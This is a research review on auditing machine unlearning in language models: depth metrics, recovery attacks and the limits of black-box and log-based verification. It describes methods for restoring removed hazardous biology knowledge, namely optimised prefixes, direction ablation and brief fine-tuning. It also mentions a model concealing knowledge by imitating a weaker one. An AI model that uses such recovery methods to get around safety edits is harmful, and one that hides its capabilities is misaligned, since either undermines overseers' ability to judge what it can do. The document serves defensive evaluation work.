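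*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies when forgetting can be reversed, using CKA along with a measure of drift and a Fisher measure like TRIAGE's. It calls forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if accuracy on the retain set collapses too. Ideal unlearning would be irreversible but not catastrophic.

One experiment used gradient ascent to apply 100 removal requests in a row to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights. The model began with 78.9% accuracy on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. At a low learning rate, these fell to 9.1% and 6.2%, but retraining on the forget set raised them to 80.0% and 65.0%. At a learning rate six times higher, both fell to about zero, and retraining raised them only to about 2%.

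Accuracy had collapsed in both cases, but the drift measure distinguished them before any retraining. It uses the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary, and averages across layers how far the edited model has moved along them. The distance was 11.5 in the reversible case and 133 in the irreversible one, and the 95% intervals over four runs did not overlap. The irreversible model had moved almost as far (121) on the retain set, so the measure was probably detecting general damage to the model rather than the loss of particular knowledge.

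Xu and colleagues also report a case of "seemingly irreversible" forgetting without collapse, using a method that changes only selected weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and retraining on part of the retain set raised it to only 46.9%. But accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by almost 10 points, and the retraining was a milder attack because it used no forget-set data. The drift was 11.8, nearly the same as in the model that recovered completely. An auditor therefore can't infer from the amount of drift whether knowledge is gone unless the method and the attack stay the same.

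### Copying activations into another model

Activation patching tests what a model's activations do by replacing some of them with another model's and then running the remaining layers. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) based the Unlearning Depth Score on this method in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. The score uses three versions of a model: the full model, trained on the forget set; the retain model, trained without it; and the unlearned model.

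They give the full model a question along with its correct answer, and record the log-probability it assigns to each token of the key fact, such as an author's name. Then they run the retain model on the same text, copy its activations at one layer into the full model at the positions that predict those tokens, and record the log-probabilities again. The average drop is

Δ₁ = average of (log p_full − log p_with retain activations)

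A large drop means that the full model's activations at this layer held something about the fact that the retain model's lack. The team ignores layers where Δ₁ is 0.05 or less. They then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's activations:

Δ₂ = average of (log p_full − log p_with unlearned activations)

If unlearning removed the knowledge at this layer, the unlearned model's activations should do as much harm as the retain model's. The share erased is therefore

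E = Δ₂ / Δ₁, limited to between 0 and 1

In a made-up example, the full model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.8. At one layer, the retain model's activations reduce this to 0.1, so Δ₁ = ln(0.8 / 0.1) = 2.08. The unlearned model's activations reduce it only to 0.4, so Δ₂ = ln(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69. Then E = 0.69 / 2.08, or one third, so about two thirds of the knowledge at this layer is still recoverable. If the unlearned model's activations had left the probability at 0.8, E would be 0.

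The score for one fact is an average over the layers, giving more weight to those where the retain model's activations did more harm:

score = Σ(Δ₁ · E) / Σ(Δ₁)

A model's score is the average over all the facts, from 0 for intact knowledge to 1 for a model like the retain model.

The full model already contains the fact, so it might produce the answer without getting the fact from the unlearned model's activations. Comparing with Δ₁ mostly controls for this, because the full model could do the same when it receives the retain model's activations. But the unlearned model was made from the full model, and its activations might fit the full model better for that reason alone.

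The validation helps to answer this objection. Lee, Kim and Jo applied the score to separately trained models that had missed some of the forget set, using TOFU's invented authors:

| Share of forget set never seen | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

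The middle rows are the informative ones. If separate training alone made activations fit badly, the model that had missed half of the facts would score well above 0.5, but it scored slightly below that. The top and bottom rows test very little, because patching a model's activations into itself should change nothing, and the model in the last row defines a score of 1.

Patching can also detect knowledge that the logit lens misses. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" rather than state that an invented author wrote historical fiction. The logit lens gave this fact an erasure score of 0.801 and detected no trace of it in several middle layers. Patching gave a depth score of only 0.209, because the full model could still use the activations from those layers to predict the answer. The unlearned model seems to have kept the fact in a form that its original output layer could no longer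 read directly.

Another model, trained to answer "I don't know", scored 0.076 overall, with 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on names, titles and other facts. The training changed what the model said about these facts but almost nothing else.

You can calculate Δ₂ without a retain model. On its own, it ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994), but it can't show how close any of them came to complete removal.

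### How to test a test

All these measures could be wrong, so Dorna and colleagues devised a way to test them on models whose knowledge is certain in advance. They trained 30 small Llama models on facts about TOFU's forget-set authors, presented as questions, paraphrases or biographies. They trained another 30 on similar-looking material without those facts, such as wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. The variety matters because a measure might otherwise respond to the style of the training text.

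A measure is faithful if it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't. The team pairs every model in one group with every model in the other and counts how many of the 900 pairs the measure ranks correctly. Guessing would get half of them right.

A measure is robust if its result still holds after the model is changed. Rounding the weights to 4 bits adds no knowledge, so the score should stay about the same. Retraining on the forget set does add knowledge, but an unlearned model should then improve no faster than a retain model learning the facts for the first time. If it improves much faster, the measure probably missed knowledge that was still in the model.

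Lee, Kim and Jo used this procedure to compare their score with 19 others. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robust to rounding | Robust to retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Fisher measure | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
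| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer you must supply before the model completes the rest. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, and ROUGE counts the words the model's answer shares with the right one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it is low if either is low. CKA's faithfulness of 0.648 is poor but better than guessing, so its overall score of 0.051 mostly reflects its sensitivity to retraining, which shifts activations everywhere.

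The exact ranking is less reliable than the broad pattern. Dorna and colleagues had given the truth ratio 0.73 overall and ROUGE 0.70. They penalized a measure only when knowledge seemed to return, or returned too fast. Lee, Kim and Jo also penalized changes in the other direction, because rounding can lower a ROUGE score by making the model write worse. This is reasonable, but it means that they designed both the winning score and the formula used to rank it. Each measure's robustness was also calculated only on models that counted as unlearned by that same measure, so the measures were tested on different sets of models.

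The evidence is also narrow. The comparison used one model with a billion weights and short facts about invented authors that it had learned by fine-tuning. Knowledge from a model's original training may behave differently, as Deeb and Roger's retraining experiments suggested. *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 measures on models that also process images. The most reliable overall was BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases much as ROUGE does.

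### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge. Li and colleagues' probes found almost nothing after unlearning with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. But in the TRIAGE experiments, retraining an RMU model restored nearly all the hazardous biology knowledge it had seemed to lose. These were different models, but both results are plausible given how RMU works.

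RMU scrambles activations at one chosen layer and, in its usual version, changes the weights of only that layer and the two before it. In a 16-layer model, the other 13 layers keep their original weights. A linear probe may therefore recover little from that layer onwards while much of the knowledge remains in the unchanged weights, in which case retraining only has to stop the scrambling.

Activation patching can give misleading results in the same way. Scrambled activations would also ruin the full model's prediction, so they could raise the depth score even if no knowledge had been removed from the weights. Because the score is capped at 1, a model that has broken down can get the same score as one that was never trained on the forget set, which hides the problem. Lee, Kim and Jo therefore recommend checking general ability as well. That check would detect a model that had broken down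 completely, but not one whose activations are scrambled only on the target subject.

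## When does a recovery test put in the knowledge it claims to find?

Retraining, optimised prompts and activation patching all add something to an unlearned model. If the model then answers correctly, the answer may have come from what the tester added. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, make the strongest case that this happens.

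The team used Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have known anything about TOFU's 200 fictional authors because it was released before they were invented. They made ten multiple-choice questions about each author, fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the test questions rose significantly, even though the team treats the training and test questions as being about different authors.

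Feng and colleagues blame spurious correlations in TOFU. For example, if right options tend to be more detailed than wrong ones, a model can learn to pick them without knowing anything about the author. The training may also have taught Phi-1.5 how to answer multiple-choice questions. Either way, a rise after retraining doesn't by itself show that an unlearned model had kept the facts. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 50%, and the same training raises the score of a model that never had the facts from 30% to 45%. Only 5 of the 20 points would be evidence of leftover knowledge.

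### Could a prompt contain the answers?

Feng and colleagues also question an attack that changes only the prompt. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) searched for a prefix of at least 100 tokens that would restore hazardous knowledge when added to a question. They adjusted the prefix until it brought the unlearned model's activations and output close to the original model's. The prefix raised the score of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

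Could the prefix have contained the answers? Choosing one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15. Feng and colleagues therefore compare

bits needed: 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430

bits available: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500

The prefix has just enough room, so they conclude that the attack may have supplied the answers.

The first figure is actually too high, because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right for free and a message that may be wrong 45% of the time can be much shorter. The minimum, from a standard result in information theory, is

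bits per question = 2 − H(0.45) − 0.45 · log₂ 3 ≈ 0.29

where H(0.45), about 0.99, is the entropy of an event with a 45% probability. That comes to about 380 bits for 1,300 questions, so the prefix had room for roughly four times what it needed.

But a prefix can have enough capacity to store the answers without actually supplying them. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, using the original model's activations on those questions as a guide. The model then got about 305 more questions right, and at most six of those answers could have come from the material used for the optimisation.

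Attackers can also leak information by trying many prefixes and keeping the one that does best on the test. Choosing one of 1,000 adds at most 10 bits. If all 1,000 left the model guessing, the luckiest one would score about 4 points above the average, far less than the 24-point gain. So the prefix probably worked as Łucki and colleagues intended, by keeping the model from recognizing the hazardous subject and then scrambling its own activations. But they give no score for the original model with the prefix, so some of the gain may come from better handling of multiple-choice questions.

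Feng and colleagues tried to show directly that a recovery test can inject knowledge. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then used this copy to optimise a prefix on seven questions. The prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Feng and colleagues' demonstration supports their objection less than it seems to. It used a model trained on the test as the guide, whereas Łucki's attack used the original Zephyr. Even with a guide trained on the test, it is hard to see how the prefix could have picked up the answers to about 170 questions from seven others. The prefix may instead have made a small model better at multiple choice. They could have checked this by optimising another prefix in the same way, using a copy of the guide that had not been trained on the test.

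### Vectors that can produce any text

The objection is much stronger for soft tokens. A model normally looks up each prompt token in a table and gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Someone who has the weights can skip the table and adjust the vector directly until the model produces a chosen text.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this for TOFU answers, optimising new vectors for each answer with the answer itself as the goal. They counted how many vectors they needed on average:

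| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No two models of the same type differed significantly, so the attack could not distinguish models that had the knowledge from models that had never had it. The vector count is a coarse measure because the team doubled it after each failed attempt, so it could have missed a small difference in difficulty.

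Their test with random text is more convincing. A single vector made a model produce 150 random characters, and ten vectors made it produce over 400. The characters came from a set of 94, so a string of 150 contains about 980 bits of information and was almost certainly not in any training data.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used one vector to get Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce even more text, up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. The model did as well on fan fiction published after its release as on old books, so it can't have been relying on memorized text. When the text was random words, a vector supplied about 4,500 bits, more than the 2,546 needed to specify every answer in WMDP's biology test.

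Both teams optimised their vectors for the exact text they wanted. An auditor who does this learns almost nothing about what the model knew. The result doesn't count against an attack that optimises one set of vectors on some facts and tests the same set on other facts.

### Right letters and wrong reasons

A model can also regain its multiple-choice score and still be unable to use the knowledge. When Feng and colleagues tested the prefix attack on the RMU model, it scored 53.9% if they took the most probable letter as its answer, but only 26.3% in another format. The paper describes this format in two ways. If the model ranked the four options by the probability of their text, 26.3% is close to chance. If it wrote its own answers, guessing would have scored almost nothing, and 26.3% would be a substantial recovery.

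Similarly, retraining restored the original accuracy when the team compared answer letters, but not when they compared the average log-probability per token of each option's text, especially after NPO. Retraining also needed fewer examples when they matched the format of the unlearning data. An attacker who guessed the wrong format might therefore conclude that the knowledge was gone.

In 2026, a researcher posted a small study on an online forum that went further by reading the recovered answers. It used unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including two based on RMU. Removing one direction from the activations of the plain RMU model raised its WMDP biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%. The researcher then asked the two models to explain answers that had changed from wrong to right:

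| Answers | Explanation supports the answer | Explanation doesn't support it | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly right | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, right throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| RMU variant, newly right | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| RMU variant, right throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine. But the same models gave a supporting explanation for only 60% to 63% of the answers they had got right all along, and in the original Llama only about 7% of explanations were contradictory. Much of the nonsense in the explanations therefore came from the damage unlearning had done to the models' writing.

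Some of the recovered answers must also be lucky guesses. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know an answer, about 15 points of a 53.9% score come from luck. The percentages are all consistent with about 30 answers per row, and with so few, even the difference between 40% and 63% could be chance. The study is good evidence that multiple-choice scores overstate recovery, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

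### Attacking a model that never knew

The most direct control is to run the same attack on a retain model. This rules out knowledge that the attack itself supplies or that can be inferred from the retained data.

*UNO* (2025) applied this control to image generators, retraining each one briefly on 20 examples of what it was meant to forget. All the unlearned models then produced fewer forgotten images than the retain model after the same training when the images were handwritten digits, but more when they were celebrity faces. Each result comes from a single run. Without the control, a reader might have counted any returning image as failed unlearning in both cases.

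Recovery can be compared by final score or by the share of the lost score regained. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), which studies models that store facts as links between people, places and things, gives the unlearned model and the retain model the same update and calculates how much of the gap to the original's score each one closes. Suppose the original scores 70%, the unlearned model 25% and the retain model 45%, and the attack raises both the unlearned and retain models to 55%. The unlearned model has closed 67% of its gap and the retain model 40%. The unlearned model's faster recovery suggests that some suppressed knowledge came back, but an attacker would get no more from it than from a model that never had the data. An auditor should report the final scores as well as the shares.

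*When Forgotten Facts Return* also avoids tuning its attack to the facts used for testing. It uses half of the forgotten facts to find the attack settings that recover the most facts from each model, and reports results on the other half.

A single retain model may not be enough to judge unlearning. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine small models and trained matching retain models without the facts they later tried to remove. When they trained the retain models again, the log-probabilities of individual facts often shifted. For nine facts in ten, the shift was at most 0.93. An unlearned model that differs from one retain model by less than this may be indistinguishable from another retain model.

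An auditor who can't retrain can still use unattacked reference models to set the scale. *Does routine compression undo LLM unlearning?*, another forum project, measured an average probability of correct TOFU answers of 0.116 for a model that had never seen the forget set and 0.881 for one trained on everything. A compressed unlearned model at 0.30 would therefore be 24% of the way from the first to the second, although dividing 0.30 by 0.881 would suggest a third. The auditor should compress the never-trained model too, in case compression changes its probabilities.

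### Facts the attack could not have taught

Testing on facts absent from the retraining data rules out direct teaching. Deeb and Roger used this control, as did Singh and colleagues in one of their attacks on JensUn. But the Phi-1.5 experiment shows that facts about different people aren't necessarily independent, so auditors need to check for independence on a model that never learned the tested facts.

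Yang and Yeung use an easy check: they compare the forgotten facts with control facts of the same kind that none of the models had been taught. Many unlearned models seemed close to the reference on the original wording. When the team reworded the facts, these models gave the forgotten ones a probability about 17 times higher than expected from the control facts. The same comparison works after retraining. If forgotten facts and control facts improve equally, the training has probably taught the form of the answers.

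A recovery test needs enough control facts. Yang and Yeung ranked four forgotten facts against the controls for each of up to 20 unlearned models. With four controls there are only 70 possible arrangements, so the smallest p-value is 1/70. After correction for testing 20 models, significance required a p-value of at most 1/400, so no model could fail, however much it retained. With 16 controls there are 4,845 arrangements, and 498 of the 820 unlearned models failed.

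### Written answers and general ability

Auditors can ask for written answers as well as multiple choice to rule out the possibility that the model has only become better at choosing letters. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results for every format in which people might use the model. Auditors should test the original model in the same formats, since it may also write worse answers than they would expect from its multiple-choice score.

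Tracking a general score such as MMLU during retraining shows whether the model regained the target knowledge or was broken and got repaired. In the forum study of the models' explanations, the researcher also fine-tuned six unlearned models on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The RMU model rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP biology while its MMLU score fell by 3 points, so general improvement can't explain the recovery. A model unlearned with gradient difference rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%.

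The researcher treats the gradient difference result as confounded, which is right if the question is whether unlearning had suppressed biology in particular, because the model had been failing at everything. But school mathematics contains no virology, so most of the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights. Checking the general score also catches the opposite mistake of crediting unlearning when a model resists an attack only because it has collapsed, like the gradient ascent model that Ataee and Triantafillou attacked.

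### Putting in as little as possible

Feng and colleagues propose that testers state an injection budget, a limit on how much information an attack may add. They admit that counting the bits in a prompt measures this information only roughly.

For fine-tuning, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a more principled measure. They record the model's prediction error ℓᵢ on each of n training answers just before training on it, and compare the total with the finished model's average error on new answers, L_test:

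EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

If 100 answers take 1.2 bits each to encode during training, and the finished model needs 1.0 bit for a new one, training has added about 20 bits of reusable information to the weights. Random labels give a result near zero because they contain nothing reusable. A single example can also show a model which of many abilities to apply, so a large improvement from a few bits suggests that the ability was already there. However, the measure counts information that helps with more examples like the training ones, which may not be the facts an auditor wants to test.

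A simpler precaution is to train on material that can't contain the answers. Yoon and colleagues took sentences in the same form as the unlearned text and replaced the key terms with nonsense, so that an enzyme "cleaves the meadow lattice". About 24 steps of training on such sentences restored almost all the forgotten information. Training on sentences in the form of the test questions restored much less, so the model wasn't just learning how to take the test.

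Łucki and colleagues tried an attack that required no training. They averaged the RMU model's activations on hazardous questions and on ordinary MMLU questions, then subtracted one average from the other. Removing the resulting direction at each layer raised the biology score from 29.9% to 54.6%, without using the original model. An average over many prompts is very unlikely to contain the answers to more than 300 additional questions. In the forum study's version of this attack, removing random directions did not recover significant knowledge, so the recovery depended on which direction was removed. For RMU at least, much of the knowledge was still in the weights.

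## Could enough questioning from outside ever settle the matter?

Retraining a model or removing a direction from its activations requires its weights, which many companies keep secret. Without them, an outside auditor can only send prompts and read the answers. In practice, this cannot show that an edit was complete, because there are too many possible prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different prompts of 20 tokens, and Che and colleagues note that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe.

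A few detailed correct answers show that a model knows a subject, but a model could also fail a thousand questions about a subject it knows. Barnett and Thiergart conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds.

A random sample of prompts can at least rule out common behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of random prompts, m, needed to see a behaviour at least once:

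m = ln(1/η) / ε

Here ε is the share of prompts that trigger the behaviour, and η is the acceptable chance of missing it. An auditor needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 10,000. Even if WMDP's 1,273 biology questions were a random sample, they would give a 95% chance only if the behaviour occurred on at least one prompt in 425. The formula also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as the auditor. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

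Benchmark questions are often public, so a model may have trained on them. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, proved that an evaluator who sees only the model's answers to such a test cannot estimate its real performance unless nearly all the inputs that matter come from a small set. The prompts people send to a chatbot are far too varied to meet that condition.

A model could also hide knowledge by imitating a weaker model. Mahran (2026) proved in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no evaluator who sees only behaviour can detect an exact imitation. A safety argument that infers a missing ability from behaviour alone must therefore assume the model isn't hiding it. Current unlearned models fall well short of exact imitation, which is why rephrased questions can reveal knowledge they still have.

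### If an auditor could try every prompt

Without these practical limits, an auditor who could see the answer to every possible prompt would know whether anyone could get the unwanted knowledge out of the model by asking. But an edit is complete only if the knowledge also can't be recovered with a stated amount of effort, which may include further training.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that even unlimited prompting can't settle how a model will behave after one more training step. They start with a set of forbidden answers, such as bomb-making instructions in reply to a request for them. A model passes the ordinary test if it gives none of these answers. It passes the stricter test if it still gives none after a single update

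θ_new = θ − α · ∇L(θ; V)

where θ is the model's weights, V is the new training data, L is the prediction error on that data and α is the step size. The theorem covers any non-empty set of forbidden answers and any training data, apart from some degenerate cases. Passing the ordinary test never guarantees passing the stricter one, even if V is a harmless mathematics problem.

The reason is that different weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to training. Take a model with two weights:

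f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

If both weights are 1, the model returns whatever number you give it. If w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, it does the same, so you cannot tell the two models apart by questioning them.

We now train each model for one gradient descent step, with a learning rate of 0.1, to output 2 when x is 1. The loss is half the squared error. Both models output 1, which is 1 too low, so the gradient for each weight is minus the other weight. The step therefore increases w₁ by 0.1 · w₂ and w₂ by 0.1 · w₁.

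| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | f(1) before | Weights after | f(1) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.1, 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 10, 0.1 | 1 | 10.01, 1.1 | 11.01 |

The first model moves a little towards the target and the second far overshoots it. In the second model, w₂ rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and the model multiplies that increase by 10.

You can choose w₁ and w₂ to give any output from 1.21 upwards after the step. If w₁ is a and w₂ is 1/a, the output is 1.01 + 0.1 · (a² + 1/a²), so setting a to about 6.3 gives 5.

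Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices in their proof. They write part of a network as two layers, W₂W₁, and replace them with W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁, where A is any invertible matrix. A and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same, but the gradients change. They show that some choice of A makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer after one step. Larger hidden layers allow more choices of A, and the number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way may grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

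The same reasoning applies to whether an edit is narrow. An edited model could match the original on every prompt the edit was not meant to affect and still behave differently from it after the next round of fine-tuning.

### How much to worry about fragile models

The theorem shows that fragile models exist, but not how common they are. Bakman and colleagues built fragile language models to demonstrate the problem and do not claim that ordinary training produces them.

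One of these, a Llama model with 3 billion weights, revealed nothing about TOFU's forget set before the update, scoring 0. After a single step on 32 general instructions, it scored 1, the maximum. A step on a different set of instructions had the same effect, but a step on GSM8K's mathematics problems left the score at 0. When the team built another version for a step a tenth as large, the score rose only from 0.03 to 0.08. So even when the team made a model fragile on purpose, the effect depended on the details of the update. The ordinary Llama's score stayed at 0 whichever data the team used at the original step size.

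Unlike the models in the proof, the fragile language models did not behave exactly like the originals. On one set of safety tests before the update, the fragile Llama responded safely 92.9% of the time and the ordinary one 97.0%. Wider testing might therefore have exposed the difference. Bakman and colleagues concede this, but argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave well on any fixed benchmark and still be fragile.

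The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimizers that rescale each step. If an optimizer moved each weight in the two-weight example by 0.1, the models' outputs would be 1.21 and 2.02, which still differ, but by much less than under plain gradient descent.

Someone who only queries a model that will never be updated has less to worry about, because only the practical limits affect them. The theorem matters more to a company that fine-tunes a model it bought, or to a developer who publishes the weights. Ordinary unlearning already produces a milder version of the problem, since much of the lost knowledge often returns after brief retraining, though that retraining usually uses related text.

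### What access to the weights adds

Anyone who could read the weights in the two-weight example would see the difference immediately. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, but an auditor who has them can update a copy and test it again. If the auditor knows exactly which update is coming, only the practical problem of testing the updated copy remains.

An auditor usually doesn't know which attack to try. An attacker can choose any training text, learning rate and number of steps, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes exhaustive testing of such attacks as computationally prohibitive. A single attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against a model that resists thousands of training steps. Tests that use the weights are stronger than tests that use only prompts, but because they can't cover every attack, they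 too give only a lower bound on what someone could recover. Few developers publish such results, and the paper identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to undo its safeguards by fine-tuning before release.

Some questions about a model can't be answered from its weights. If you ask a company to delete your data, you may want to know whether the current model was trained on it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that you can't determine this from the weights, because training can produce the same weights with or without a given piece of data.

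Models learn from batches of examples, and each training step depends only on the batch's average gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which is its guess for a number, and its loss on an example x is ½(w − x)². The gradient is w − x. A batch containing 2 and 6 has an average gradient of w − 4, and so does a batch containing 3 and 5. If the person who supplied the 6 asks for its deletion, the company could leave the model unchanged and claim to have trained on 3 and 5.

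Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder could return an identical one and leave the castle intact. A dishonest builder could paint another friend's brick to match.

They proved that such substitutes become easier to find as batches get larger, because large batches from the same source have similar averages. They also tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits and found substitute batches of 1,000 images that lacked the deleted image but reproduced a training step to within about 10⁻⁶.

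You could object that if the model could equally have come from other data, the deleted example left no trace worth removing. That is reasonable if the concern is what the model can reveal, but less convincing if the concern is whether the company complied with the request, since in this scenario it did nothing.

### Proving what the company did

Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only claim an auditor can check is that the company ran a particular unlearning procedure. One possible proof is a training log that records the weights before and after each step, along with the examples used. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that the results match. But a company that has the genuine log can keep all the recorded weights and replace only the batches that contained the deleted example. The verifier has to allow for small rounding differences between computers, and the results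 from the substitute batches may fall within that allowance.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) later found this kind of forgery harder than it first seemed. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, they measured the rounding differences in honest logs. For the same kind of digit-reading network, repeating a step on the same hardware gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the error in Thudi's substitutes. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences at the two higher levels of numerical precision.

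Replacing one example in a batch of 100 was easier. With low-precision arithmetic, some of these forged steps had errors no larger than those of honest steps. The results varied during training, though, and a forger has to replace the example every time it appears.

The verifier also has to set the right error threshold. A log that a company made honestly on one type of chip could differ by 10⁻⁶ when Suliman and colleagues recomputed it on another, so a verifier who allowed only 10⁻⁸ would wrongly accuse the company. Baluta and colleagues argued for allowing no error, but that works only if the verifier has the original hardware and software.

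Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that the set of data points that can stand in for a deleted one shrinks very quickly as the verifier's tolerance ε gets smaller, at a rate of about

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in a data point and r depends on the model's gradients. If d − r is 20, making the tolerance 100 times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10²⁰. They conclude that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. But a forger searches for substitutes instead of drawing them at random, and Thudi's came from the same ordinary dataset. They would not look unusual, although they matched less precisely.

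None of this evidence comes from large language models. The largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than 6 million weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, a log of 100,000 steps at 14 gigabytes each would take up 1.4 million gigabytes.

Cryptography might replace the log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two published forging methods. Thudi and colleagues warn that proving the computation isn't enough, because a company could correctly run a step on a substitute batch. The verifier would also need evidence of where the data came from.

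Even an honestly executed procedure may not remove the data's influence. Certified unlearning addresses this by comparing all the models that an unlearning procedure might produce with those that a reference procedure might produce from the retain set alone. For any set of possible models S, it requires

Pr(U in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(R in S) + δ

and the same with U and R exchanged. U is the unlearned model and R the reference model, both of which vary because training involves randomness. This ε measures how far the probabilities may differ. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than the other. If ε is 50, one outcome could be 5 × 10²¹ times likelier, so the guarantee is worthless.

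Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested such guarantees by training and unlearning small models many times. Each time, they randomly chose which batches to include and then unlearn. They then tried to guess the choice from the finished model. Guesses that beat chance put a lower limit on ε. These lower limits were very small for methods with mathematical guarantees, but often exceeded 50 for methods such as gradient ascent.

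This audit can disprove a guarantee but can't prove one, because another auditor might guess better. It also tests a procedure, so it gives no evidence that a company ran that procedure on your data. Auditing a large language model this way would mean repeating its full training many times, which would cost far too much.

### When the company supplies the evidence

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that people who request deletion rarely see any of this process. It proposes checking the model's internal activations instead of its answers, but acknowledges that ordinary updates also change those activations. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) divided the existing checks into two types and found ways for a dishonest company to pass both while keeping the information.

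Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, want companies to give users evidence of deletion. Their measure is the average gap, over the tokens of an answer, between the original and unlearned models:

G = average of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

If G is clearly higher for the deleted data than for the rest, the company can show that unlearning affected the right material. When a method leaves too small a gap, the company trains the model further to widen it.

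This is weak evidence of deletion. The company calculates G itself, and a model that had only learned to suppress the answers could also have a large gap. In the system Tiwary and colleagues propose, the original model still drafts each response, and the software rejects any draft with too large a gap and has the model write another. The company therefore still runs a model that was trained on the deleted material, even though users may never see that material.

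### Deleted data and removed knowledge

Suppose a newspaper asks a company to remove an article from a model's training data. The company could retrain the model without the article and prove that it had done so. The new model might still answer questions about the events correctly because other newspapers covered them, but the company would still have removed the article. Proof that it met this kind of request therefore has to be about how the model was trained.

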